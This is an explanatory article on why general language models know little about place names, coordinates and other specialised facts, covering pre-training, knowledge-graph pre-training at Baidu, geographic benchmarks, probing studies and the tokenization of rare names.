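# Why general language models lack place names, coordinates and other specialised facts, and whether pre-training on knowledge graphs supplies them

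## What does a language model learn in pre-training, and what does a knowledge graph hold?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, it is trained on billions of words, and nearly all the facts it can later produce come from them. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a station and the district it lies in, or a firm and a brand it owns. General text leaves out many of the facts that specialised work depends on, and since about 2019 researchers have tried to supply them by pre-training language models on the contents of knowledge graphs.

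*ERNIE-GeoL* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese mapping service Baidu Maps used generic models (pre-trained on general text, with no specialised data) in its place search, recommendations and voice assistant. The services improved at first, but further work on the generic models brought almost no gains. The engineers attributed much of this plateau to missing knowledge of place names and locations, and built their own model, ERNIE-GeoL, trained on a graph of places and searches.

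Their account of the plateau rests on experience inside the company, and they don't plot it, but their published scores are consistent with it. Three generic models, BERT (2018) and its refinements RoBERTa (2019) and ERNIE 2.0 (2020), averaged 0.626, 0.628 and 0.631 over five map tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two years of better generic pre-training raised the average by half a percentage point. All three models had about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so these scores don't show whether a much larger generic model would have improved on the plateau.

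### Learning by guessing words

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. At each point where it has to guess, it spreads a total probability of 1 over the whole vocabulary. The training program compares this spread with the token that really stood there and computes a loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct token}),$$

which is about 4.6 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if it gave it 0.9. The program then nudges the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Pre-training repeats this step over an enormous amount of text.

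Two prediction tasks are common in pre-training. In masked language modelling, which *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made popular, the model recovers randomly chosen tokens from the words on both sides. *BERT* chose 15% of the tokens in each passage, replaced 80% of those with a blank and 10% with a random wrong token, and left the other 10% unchanged. Not all of them became blanks because a model trained only on passages with blanks would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. In next-word prediction, the model moves from left to right and predicts each token from the ones before it. OpenAI's GPT models were trained this way, as are nearly all of today's chat models, since a model that can predict the next word can also write.

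Under both procedures, a model learns a fact only when the fact helps it predict a word in the training text. Take the sentence "Beijing railway station is in Dongcheng District", and suppose for simplicity that "Dongcheng" is a single token. A model that has not linked the station to the district will spread its guess over all the districts of Beijing, which gives a higher loss. Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of "Dongcheng" in this context, and the model learns the fact as a result. If knowing the district never helps the model predict a word, training gives it no reason to learn the link, however often the station's name appears in other contexts.

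Some facts are easy for a model to learn because a pattern predicts them. Beijing railway station, for example, is presumably in Beijing. Other facts follow no pattern, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats these "arbitrary facts" as a separate source of error. Models seldom get the famous ones wrong (the paper's example is Einstein's birthday), because the training text repeats them so often. Coordinates are arbitrary too, at least after the first few digits. The station's name indicates the city, which fixes the latitude to within a fraction of a degree, but no rule predicts the third decimal place, which corresponds to about a hundred metres.

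Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, tested whether models recall a fact better when the entities it links appear together more often in the training text. An entity is a particular named thing, such as a person, a company or a street. They trained eight small models from scratch on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tested them on an existing set of facts, each linking two entities. For each fact, they counted the training sentences that mention both entities. They then wrote one sentence per candidate answer ("The capital of Uganda is ..." with each city in turn) and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The models were right 79% to 89% of the time on facts with roughly a thousand or more matching sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time on the rest. The count is crude, because a sentence can mention both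 entities without stating the fact, and the largest model had only 432 million parameters. But the low-scoring group includes facts with up to about a thousand matching sentences, and a fact about a neighbourhood pharmacy would probably have three at most.

The choice of training text makes the problem worse for places. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, keeping only Wikipedia's running text and leaving out lists, tables and headers. Articles on places usually print the coordinates in a box beside the text or a line above it, so this kind of filter removes most of them. The practice was common enough that Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data to companies, advertises a dataset, updated in May 2026, in which the non-prose sections arrive "neatly structured instead of discarded". Newer models are trained on far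 more data than BERT, including raw tables and data files, and some coordinates reach them that way.

Most places have no article. The same dataset holds 7.6 million English articles on all subjects, while Baidu's graph holds 40 million points of interest (POIs) from one company's map. A POI is a single mapped place, such as a shop, a station or a school.

### What later training adds

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this knowledge by training a model on a fact and then asking a question about it without repeating the fact in the prompt. For comparison, it gives the original model, which was not trained on the fact, the same question with the fact in the prompt. A map service that fetches an address from its database and gives it to the model works in the second way, so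 the model doesn't need to know the address.

Two kinds of further training can change a model's weights after pre-training. One is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of a particular task. Devlin and colleagues added a single new output layer to BERT and adjusted the whole network on examples with known answers, which took at most an hour on one of Google's AI machines. For fine-tuning on search queries, Baidu had annotators mark 60,000 queries with one of four intents (a specific place, a type of place, an address or a bus route) and used 50,000 of them for training. A model can learn to sort queries from such examples, but it cannot learn 40 million places from them.

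Continued pre-training trains a model to predict words in new text, such as a hospital's records or sentences generated from a database. It is the natural way to add facts in bulk, but it has the limits of word prediction. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on individual facts by next-word prediction. When training and test both used the same plain question-and-answer layout, the model answered 78% of rephrased questions correctly, about as many as when the fact was in the prompt (80%). When the same questions came in a chat format, it answered 30% correctly. What the model had learned was largely tied to the format of the training text. The training made twenty passes over each fact, which is extreme, and long training on varied text may well do better.

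### Five facts about a station

The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world. Its nodes stand for entities and its edges for the relations between them. An edge and the nodes at its two ends form a triple of subject, relation and object. Five triples are enough to make a small graph around Beijing railway station.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
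|---|---|---|
| Beijing railway station | lies in | Dongcheng District |
| Dongcheng District | is part of | Beijing |
| Beijing railway station | is a terminus of | Beijing–Shanghai railway |
| Beijing railway station | has as neighbour on subway Line 2 | Jianguomen |
| Beijing railway station | has coordinates | 39.9023° N, 116.4210° E |

The object can be another entity or, as in the last row, a plain value. Triples also chain together. The first two rows imply that the station is in Beijing, and a program can follow such links for any number of steps.

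Prose can also convey a place's neighbours, at least for a landmark in a capital city. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Railway Station* (2023) opens by placing the station between Jianguomen and Chongwenmen on the eastern Second Ring Road, lists seven railways that meet there, and gives the size of the site, 250,000 square metres. Those opening paragraphs lack the coordinates in the last row of the table, such as 39.9023, because people writing for travellers have no reason to include them.

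A map database has every reason to record such details, and I think this is the deepest difference between the two kinds of source. OpenStreetMap's node for the subway stop at the same station gives its position as 39.9036434, 116.4209407, lists its name in six languages, and records that it belongs to Line 2. The seventh decimal place is about a centimetre, which is surely finer than anyone measured. These coordinates put the stop about 150 metres north of the point in the table.

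Readers learn from prose that two places are close only if the text mentions them together. A program can calculate the distance between any two places from their coordinates, even if no sentence has ever mentioned both.

Three open sources supply much of this data. Wikidata, the general knowledge graph that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, held more than 123 million entries of all kinds in October 2026 and has a dedicated field for coordinates. GeoNames, a gazetteer (a dictionary of places), lists over 12 million features under more than 25 million names, with latitude and longitude. It draws on official sources such as the US Geological Survey and Britain's Ordnance Survey. OpenStreetMap is a world map that anyone can edit. Its *database statistics* (2026) count about 11 billion points in mid-November, of which some 300 million carry a description; most of the rest only trace the shape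 of roads and buildings. OpenStreetMap is a map database rather than a knowledge graph, but its records convert easily into triples.

None of these is complete. Wikimedia Australia's *Coordinate Me 2026* announces a month-long contest in May to add or correct the coordinates of caves, wetlands, hospitals and other places in Wikidata, which implies that some are still missing.

*Large Knowledge Model* (Chen, 2023) compares language models with knowledge graphs. Language models cover far more ground and cope with new tasks, but their knowledge is hard to inspect and they produce false statements. Knowledge graphs are accurate and readable, but hard to extend and poor at going beyond what they contain. Chen also notes that people typically build knowledge graphs from written descriptions. A graph extracted from Wikipedia's prose holds little that a model could not have encountered by reading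 Wikipedia, though the graph may present it more plainly. Baidu's graph comes from a database of places and from logs of what users searched for and where they went, and very little of that was ever prose.

### Unknown names and unknown locations

Huang and colleagues divide the missing knowledge into two parts. The first is knowledge of toponyms, or place names. Most names on a map rarely appear in a generic model's training data, so the model learns little about what they refer to or which other names go with them. One Baidu user looking for a company called Yizi Food typed "Yichi Food" and got the street name slightly wrong. To match that query to the right record, a model has to recognise a misspelling of a name that was probably never in its training data.

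The second part is spatial knowledge: where a place is and how it lies in relation to other places. The most direct test is geocoding, which means turning a place name or address into coordinates. After fine-tuning on more than two million addresses, ERNIE 2.0, the best of the generic models, placed 46% of test addresses within three kilometres of their true position. On address parsing, where the model splits an address into parts such as province, street and building, it scored 0.85 out of 1. The two scores are not directly comparable, but parsing is probably the easier task. A model can tell that the word before "Street" is a street name even if it has never seen that word, while the wording of an address gives no similar clue to its latitude.

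More text about places should narrow the first gap but may do less for the second, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the training task as well as the data. Even if the training text included every coordinate on Earth, digit by digit, word prediction would penalise a wrong first digit and a wrong last digit equally. In the station's latitude, 39.9023°, an error of one in the first digit shifts the location by about 1,100 kilometres, while the same error in the last digit shifts it by about eleven metres. ERNIE-GeoL is therefore pre-trained to predict where each place falls on a grid laid over the Earth's surface, as well as to fill in hidden words.

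## How much do current models know about where places are?

ERNIE 2.0, the best generic model in Baidu's comparison, was small, and its training text probably contained few coordinates. Today's larger open models have over a thousand times as many parameters, and coordinates are now fairly common in their training text. *Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) cites a count in which about 19% of documents in Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much pre-training text, contained geospatial data. A prominent source was Google Maps links, which often contain a place's name and coordinates in one string. Current models very likely know far more geography than ERNIE did. They know a good deal at the scale of countries and provinces, but they usually get towns wrong and nearly always answer street-level questions incorrectly.

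### From coordinates to a city

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on 57,800 questions about 18,196 places from GeoNames, divided into 17 tasks. Nine tasks need only arithmetic on coordinates, such as the distance between two points. The other eight also need knowledge of the world, such as whether Lyon lies east of Paris. The models ranged from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None could search the web or consult a map. The prompts contained no worked examples and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and most models with built-in reasoning had it set to low or off. More reasoning would probably have helped with the arithmetic, but it can't do much when a model never learned the fact it needs.

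In the most relevant task here, the model must name the city at a given pair of coordinates. For 48.8566, 2.3522, the correct answer is Paris, though most of the questions are about much smaller places. The researchers scored the country, province and city separately.

| Model | Country right | Province right | City right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 72.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4% | 61.7% | 16.8% |
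| GPT-5.1 | 81.1% | 61.2% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 48.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.5% | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 26.4% | 1.0% |

Across all 14 models, the country was right in 59% to 97% of cases, the province in 26% to 73% and the city in 1% to 23%. (In one of their tables Truong and colleagues swap the city scores of GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. The figure above agrees with their other results.)

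Wrong answers tend to be larger places in the right area. Given the coordinates of Villanueva, a town in northern Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, a larger town in the same department. Maicao is a reasonable guess for a model that can infer only the region from the coordinates and was trained on thousands of sentences about Maicao but only a handful about Villanueva.

The city scores understate what the models know around big cities, by an amount nobody has measured. GeoNames gives each city a single reference point, and an answer that names the adjacent suburb counts as wrong. The list of "cities" also includes Wimbledon, so a model that answered "London" for Wimbledon's coordinates would presumably get no credit. This barely affects the province scores, and even the best model got the province wrong more than a quarter of the time.

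### Stored records or a rough map?

A model could get these answers right because it stored pairs of coordinates and names from some list in its training text, or because it has a general sense of which coordinates go with which part of the world. Truong and colleagues ran two checks to distinguish between these explanations.

In one test, they moved the coordinates by random amounts before asking, with typical shifts ranging from 10 metres to one kilometre. A model that had stored exact strings of digits should do worse once the digits change, but accuracy hardly changed. The average city score was 7.4% on exact coordinates and 7.0% at the largest shift, and it varied between 5.8% and 9.3% at the shifts in between, with no trend. The country score stayed between 79% and 82%.

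Truong and colleagues take this as a sign of "genuine coordinate understanding", which seems too strong. One kilometre is about 0.009 degrees of latitude, so the shift usually doesn't change the first decimal place, and many cities are several kilometres across. A model that had only memorised that Porto is around 41.1, −8.6 would pass. City accuracy was also only 7%, so it had little room to fall. The check does rule out memorisation that depends on the exact digits.

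The other check gives a city's name and one of its coordinates, and asks for the missing coordinate. One question gives the name San Diego and the latitude 10.33384°, and asks for the longitude. (The Californian San Diego is at about 33° north, so the question must mean another city of that name.) A model that had memorised the GeoNames list could complete the record. An answer counted as right if it fell within 0.1 degrees, which is about eleven kilometres of latitude and at most that much of longitude. The average score was 8.3%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 12.4%, so the models could not reproduce most of the entries they were asked about.

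*How does a blind model see the earth*, an August 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, shows the rough map. Its author asked models whether each point on a global grid was land or water, and shaded the point by the probability the model gave to "Land". The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, labelled everything as land. The 7-billion-parameter model produced a few smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and the biggest models produced recognisable continents. The smoothness matters because a model that had stored only individual cities would show spikes of land around them, with noise elsewhere.

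Truong and colleagues gave the models coordinates and four cities of the same name in different countries, and asked which city was at those coordinates. The average score was 99.5%, which looks inconsistent with the poor city scores. The same coarse knowledge probably explains this result, since knowing roughly where each country is would be enough to choose the right city.

### Arithmetic without geography

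The models were often much better at arithmetic than at geography. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on computing the distance between two pairs of coordinates and 99.9% on compass bearings, but it could still be unable to name the town it was measuring the distance to.

The two abilities also vary differently across the world. Averaged over the models, the distance score lay between 75% and 83% in each of ten regions. The share of cities named correctly was 14.7% in North America, 11.0% in Western Europe, 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. The distance task relies on arithmetic, which is the same everywhere, so uneven training text is the obvious explanation for the gap in naming cities. All the prompts were in English, though, and some of the gap might close if the questions about Chinese towns were in Chinese. Truong and colleagues also cite WorldBench (2024), an earlier benchmark that tested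 models on national statistics such as population. Error rates there were 1.5 times higher for Sub-Saharan Africa than for North America, so the gap is not limited to coordinates.

If the models can calculate but lack the coordinates, putting the coordinates in the prompt should help, and it did. On 22 questions about the direction from one city to another, GPT-4.1 went from 9 right to 14. People tend to assume that Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States, and the model made the same mistake until the prompt contained the two latitudes (45.5° for Portland, 43.7° for Toronto). On 66 questions about routes and nearby places from another benchmark, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 81.8%, which is four more right answers. Both samples are very small, and the model still got eight of the 22 direction questions wrong with the coordinates in the prompt. According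 to Truong and colleagues, an earlier method, GeoLLM (2024), included OpenStreetMap data in its prompts, which brought out geographic knowledge that the models already had.

Fine-tuning is another possible way to supply the knowledge. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 34,680 of their own questions with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Calculation mostly improved. Accuracy rose from 0% to 26% on the area of a polygon and from 6% to 25% on finding a point part of the way between two others, but it fell on bearings.

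The model's geographic knowledge got worse. Its accuracy at choosing between cities of the same name fell from 99.7% to 82.6%, and its accuracy at judging which direction one named city lies from another fell from 42.5% to 22.9%, about what guessing among four options would give. The average over the eight knowledge tasks dropped by only 1.6 points because accuracy at picking the odd city out of five rose from 8% to 65%. The other seven tasks lost about ten points on average. The 8% starting score was below the 20% expected from guessing, so part of that gain probably came from the model learning what form of answer the task requires.

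The largest loss, 25 points on sorting cities by continent, may also be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.5% on this task and the small Qwen3-8B scored 96.5%, so the scores probably don't reflect how much geography the models know. Even so, the training run doesn't support the idea that a model learns where places are from practice questions. After training on 2,040 examples of naming a city from its coordinates, the model answered 1.7% of new examples correctly, up from 0.8%.

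### From a name to coordinates

Finding coordinates from a name matters more in practice, because people using a map usually start with a name. Masis and O'Connor tested this on 1,000 places that have both an English Wikipedia article and an OpenStreetMap entry. They gave three open models each place's name and country and asked for its coordinates, either as a central point or as a box around the place. The average error was 215 to 326 kilometres for the central point and 222 to 333 kilometres for the middle of the box.

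To measure reasoning separately from knowledge, they then hid the name and gave the model a description of where the place is, like "about midway between Winsford and Crewe", with the coordinates of the places it mentions. A later experiment in the same paper used the descriptions without coordinates, and the three sets of results are best compared with one another.

| Average error of the box (km) | Name and country | Description only | Description with coordinates |
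|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 333 | 115 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 222 | 120 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 264 | 69 | 92 |

Masis and O'Connor compare the first and last columns and conclude that the models reason about locations better than they know them. That seems right, but the last column partly measures copying. The models often returned a box made from the highest and lowest coordinates in the prompt. Since the places in a description usually adjoin or contain the target, this gives a small error without much reasoning.

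The middle column is more surprising. Without coordinates, every model did much better from a description than from the place's name, and the largest model even did slightly better than when it had the coordinates. This is probably because descriptions of obscure places mention better-known ones, such as Crewe, which the model may well be able to locate.

A few very large errors can also dominate an average. The models sometimes dropped the minus sign from a coordinate, which moves a place in Texas to Asia. Twenty errors of 10,000 kilometres among 1,000 answers would add 200 kilometres to the average, so the typical error is probably much smaller than the averages in the table.

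Location estimates are less accurate when they rely on coordinates recalled by a language model. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model made an average error of 241 kilometres when Google Maps supplied the coordinates of the places in each description, and 628 kilometres when Llama 3.3 supplied them from its weights.

GPT-5.1, a newer model, shows the same split between reasoning and knowledge. It named 13% of cities from their coordinates, but it had the lowest average error of the methods compared on a task where it could work out locations from other information. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) deals with place names that appear on museum specimen labels but in no gazetteer. To locate each place, GPT-5.1 had the specimens' coordinates and labels describing where they were collected relative to the place, such as a number of miles north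 of it. The model reversed each relation to point from the specimen to the place, converted miles to kilometres and the offset to degrees, and gave most weight to specimens collected at the place itself.

Models also struggle with questions about how places relate to each other, even though the answers need no digits. In *GeoBenchmark*, Abayomi, Moreno and colleagues turned map data into yes/no and multiple-choice questions about direction, distance and which areas touch or contain each other. They report that models with strong general recall still find these questions hard.

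### Coordinates inside the network

These results seem to conflict with a well-known 2023 finding that a language model contains a map of the world. The finding comes from probing, in which a researcher feeds place names into a model, records the activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer), and fits a linear formula that converts them into latitude and longitude. The researcher then tests whether the formula also works for places that were not used to fit it.

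Early attempts on small models did poorly. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres for models such as BERT and GPT-2. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested Llama 2 on nearly 40,000 places around the world. For the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, the formula for predicting coordinates reached an R² of 0.91, meaning that its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates. When plotted, they look like a slightly smeared map of the world. Accuracy rose with model size, a trend that *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) examines over a wider range of models. *More than Correlation* (2023) found similar maps in the DeBERTa and GPT-Neo model families.

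A high R² on a world map is consistent with poor knowledge of where towns are, because places on Earth are up to 20,000 kilometres apart and getting the country right accounts for nearly all the variation. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that a rule placing every location at the average position of its country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama 2. When Barenholtz repeated the probe on the 7-billion-parameter version, it reached 0.88, yet half of its predictions were more than about 760 kilometres off, farther than from Paris to Marseille. Within a country, the predictions followed the true north-south and east-west order only weakly, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.23.

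Gurnee and Tegmark's results show the same thing. For places within New York City, R² fell to 0.36 even with the largest model. Their world list also left out any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, which excluded little-known places such as neighbourhood pharmacies.

It is less clear whether the activations amount to a map. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of formula to static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near each other, and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 from the words in the place names. Using a separate vector for each place's Wikipedia article raised this to 0.79. Much of the signal therefore comes from places in the same country appearing in text alongside the same languages, institutions and neighbours. The Llama model was clearly better than either baseline, and Barenholtz does not claim that it has no map. When Gurnee and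 Tegmark withheld whole countries while fitting the formula, it placed them in roughly the right direction but the wrong position, which is weak evidence for something map-like.

The dispute over whether the network contains a map hardly matters for a map service, because any such map has a resolution of hundreds of kilometres. That is consistent with a model that can name a place's country but not its city.

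### Newer models

Two papers from November 2026 test some of the successors to the models above. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, the coordinates of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. They asked the models to describe each location and compared the results with the hosts' own descriptions. Before fine-tuning, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 scored worse than descriptions drawn at random from other listings, and Gemma 4 scored only slightly better. These scores somewhat understate what the models know, because hosts wrote the random descriptions in the style that the scoring rewards, which a model can't know before fine-tuning. But Los Angeles and London are two of the most written-about cities in the world, and a model that knew them well should still score comfortably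 above random descriptions.

*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models on 70 questions about West Lafayette, a university town in Indiana, such as the coordinates of a gym, the cycling distance between two buildings, or the five supermarkets nearest to a school. Without tools, GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 9.4%, GPT-6 Sol 11.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 12.0%. Raising GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score to 4.3%. Models scored above zero with any consistency only on questions about compass direction, where GPT-6 Luna got 20% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40%. Guessing among the eight directions would give 12.5%. With tools that query a map database, GPT-6 Luna scored 99.3%, so it could answer the questions when it had access to the data.

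Models' errors about places are often hard for a user to spot, because an invented café on a real street looks just like a real one. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts these errors into invented places and relations, omissions of real ones, and wrong attributes.

These scores can't be compared with the 1% to 23% for naming cities to judge whether models have improved, because Choudhary and colleagues count a coordinate as right only if it lies within 50 metres, and a distance only if it is within 1%. In a small pilot, they asked GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash to convert place names to coordinates and back in four American cities, with ten questions of each kind per city. Average errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres, far less than the 200 kilometres or more that Masis and O'Connor measured, although knowing the city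 helps the models a great deal. The errors were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York.

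## Why are rare names represented badly?

Language models struggle with little-known places partly because of how they read the names. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trace the loss of rarely mentioned facts through four levels. In pre-training, a rare fact produces few corrections to the weights. In the network's representations, rare names break into fragments and share space with more common things. Later training, meant to make the model helpful and safe, can teach it to hedge on obscure questions. When the model answers, unlikely words drop out, and strong parts of the prompt can outweigh weaker ones. Names are affected mostly in the representations and during answering. The survey reports no experiments of its own, and the evidence for some of these mechanisms is much better than for others.

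### How a tokenizer splits a name

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding or a similar method. Byte-pair encoding starts with a large sample of text split into single characters. It joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces. A string that occurs often in the sample ends up as one token, and a rare string stays in several. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that words drawn at random from a large English dictionary average between two and three tokens each, while the 10,000 most common words average fewer than two.

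Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, show the output of four tokenizers for Helsinki and Raysko Praskalo, a waterfall in Bulgaria. They also asked each model which country each place is in.

| Model | Helsinki | Answer | Raysko Praskalo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | Hels·ink·i | Finland | Ray·sko Pr·ask·alo | Slovenia |
| Mistral 7B | H·els·ink·i | Finland | R·ays·ko Pr·ask·alo | Russia |
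| Qwen2.5 7B | Helsinki | Finland | Rays·ko Pr·ask·alo | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| Llama 3 8B | Helsinki | Finland | Rays·ko Pr·ask·alo | Serbia |

All four models placed the waterfall in the wrong country, but each country they named has a Slavic language. They evidently got some information from the pieces of its name, but not enough to identify Bulgaria. Phi and Mistral also split the name Helsinki but still answered correctly, so a model can learn a fragmented name if it occurs often enough.

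Pawar and colleagues then looked at 2,879 geography questions. They gave each question a penalty for split words, which was higher when the pieces were unexpected in context, and tested whether the questions a model answered wrongly had higher penalties. For Phi, Mistral and Qwen they clearly did. For Llama the result depended on the version of the penalty and the statistical test, and its wrongly answered questions contained fewer split words on average than its correctly answered ones. Pawar and colleagues call tokenization a weak cause among many. Names that the tokenizer splits are usually also rare in the training text, and these tests can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity.

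The link between rarity and splitting into several tokens is well measured, though for people's names. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Under 5% of the names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. A rise of one standard deviation in a name's log frequency nearly tripled the odds that at least one tokenizer had a single token for it.

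### From fragments back to a name

Each token has a starting vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts whenever the token occurs. In Qwen and Llama, the Bulgarian name Raysko Praskalo begins with the token "Rays", the same token that occurs in reports on the Tampa Bay Rays, a baseball team. Text about baseball has presumably shaped its starting vector far more than text about Bulgaria has.

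The network then has to replace this borrowed meaning with the meaning of the whole name. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) traced how this happens, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the first layers, the last piece of a word collects information from the earlier pieces through attention, which moves information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's stored knowledge, then supply a representation of the whole word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found a related pattern in the early layers of two Llama models, where the last token of a name such as Neil Young loses information about which tokens make up the name.

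To check whether the model had assembled the word, Kaplan and colleagues took the internal vector of its last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from the best layers, the model reproduced 64% of the words that its tokenizer splits. For 22.6% of these words, it failed with vectors from every layer. The name of a waterfall mentioned only a handful of times in the training data probably belongs to that last group, so the model has to rely on the pieces of the name and the rest of the sentence.

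The rest of the sentence may help. If a model already represents the nearby town of Kalofer well, a text that mentions the waterfall along with Kalofer gives it a good clue. But a few mentions can also mislead. If the name occurs in only three sentences, all about one climbing accident, training ties it to accidents as firmly as to Bulgaria. Famous places have a milder version of this problem. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, point out that writers mention Sydney together with Melbourne, some 700 kilometres away, more often than with Canada Bay, a suburb of Sydney. They also searched for descriptions of places in Australia with a text encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. Austria came ninth, ahead of New South Wales, Tasmania and every major Australian city, probably because its name looks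 similar.

The first direct comparisons of frequent and infrequent names used people's names. Nayeem and Rafiei cite studies from 2020 and 2021 which found that models represent infrequent names less reliably. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) counted 608 first names in BERT's pre-training text and found that names kept as a single token were more frequent on average than names split into several. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) reported that rare names such as Andrine and Leuven activated different neurons in GPT-2 than names such as Mary and James did. It did not claim that this explained why the model's answers differed. Both results concern early models and are mainly of historical interest.

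Nayeem and Rafiei tried to separate the effect of splitting a name into several tokens from the effect of its rarity in newer models. They formed 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one split into two or three tokens. The names in each pair were matched on frequency among voters, length and demographic associations. The two kinds of name still differed in how strongly they inclined the models towards words such as "excellent" or "promising" partway through the network. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting caused this difference, because nobody outside the companies that trained the models can count how often each name occurred in the training text.

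Two other results suggest that splitting does little harm on its own. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) compared a model whose vocabulary was designed to divide medical terms sensibly with one with an ordinary vocabulary. Both were about equally good at guessing hidden words, except the most frequent ones. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models did worse on Arabic names that were a single token than on names split into several, especially when the single token was also an ordinary Arabic word. The main problem is probably scarce or misleading context, and splitting mostly just occurs alongside it.

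Badhe and colleagues describe another problem with representations, which they call interference. A network has to represent far more things than there are numbers in each of its vectors, so it stores them in overlapping directions. In the theoretical work they cite, the overlap falls mostly on things that occur rarely. An obscure town would then be easy to confuse with whatever overlaps with it, though this is still a conjecture for place names.

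### One name, many places

Many small places share a name with a bigger one. The 2006 paper *Geocoding multilingual texts* counted 244 places called Aleksandrovka in one gazetteer, along with 205 San Antonios, 102 San Franciscos and 15 Parises. One of Horde-Vo and colleagues' test sets consists of Wikipedia articles on 5,000 places chosen for their ambiguous names.

The 2006 system chose between places with the same name by giving each a weight, from 80 for a capital to 10 for a village, so it picked Paris in France over Paris in Texas unless the text contained a clue. Language models learn much the same default from how often each place appears in their training text. The models tested by Truong and colleagues, for example, took Rye for the English town and not its Australian namesake. The default is usually right, since most people who write "Paris" mean the capital of France, but it is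 wrong for the places that a model knows least about. Local writing doesn't help much, because a newspaper in Paris, Texas, has little reason to add the name of the state.

Tests of rare facts often exclude questions about shared names. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions to measure how much models know and removed 89 of them because of shared names or ambiguous answers. This makes the measurement cleaner, but the scores don't show how often models confuse things that share a name, an error that map services have to deal with every day.

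Sometimes the clue is there and the model still gives the popular answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, named this effect and found that it grew with the imbalance between the popular and the unpopular condition in the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then measured it under controlled conditions. They trained models from scratch on artificial facts made of randomly chosen tokens. Popular and unpopular facts shared part of their wording but had different answers, and the popular ones were 2 to 100 times as numerous. The researchers measured how often a model gave the popular answer when asked for the unpopular fact, and divided this by how often it gave that answer when it was correct. This relative error rate R followed a simple law,

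$$R = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right),$$

where P is the ratio of popular to unpopular facts, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The rate also rose when the shared wording was long compared with the part that distinguished the two facts.

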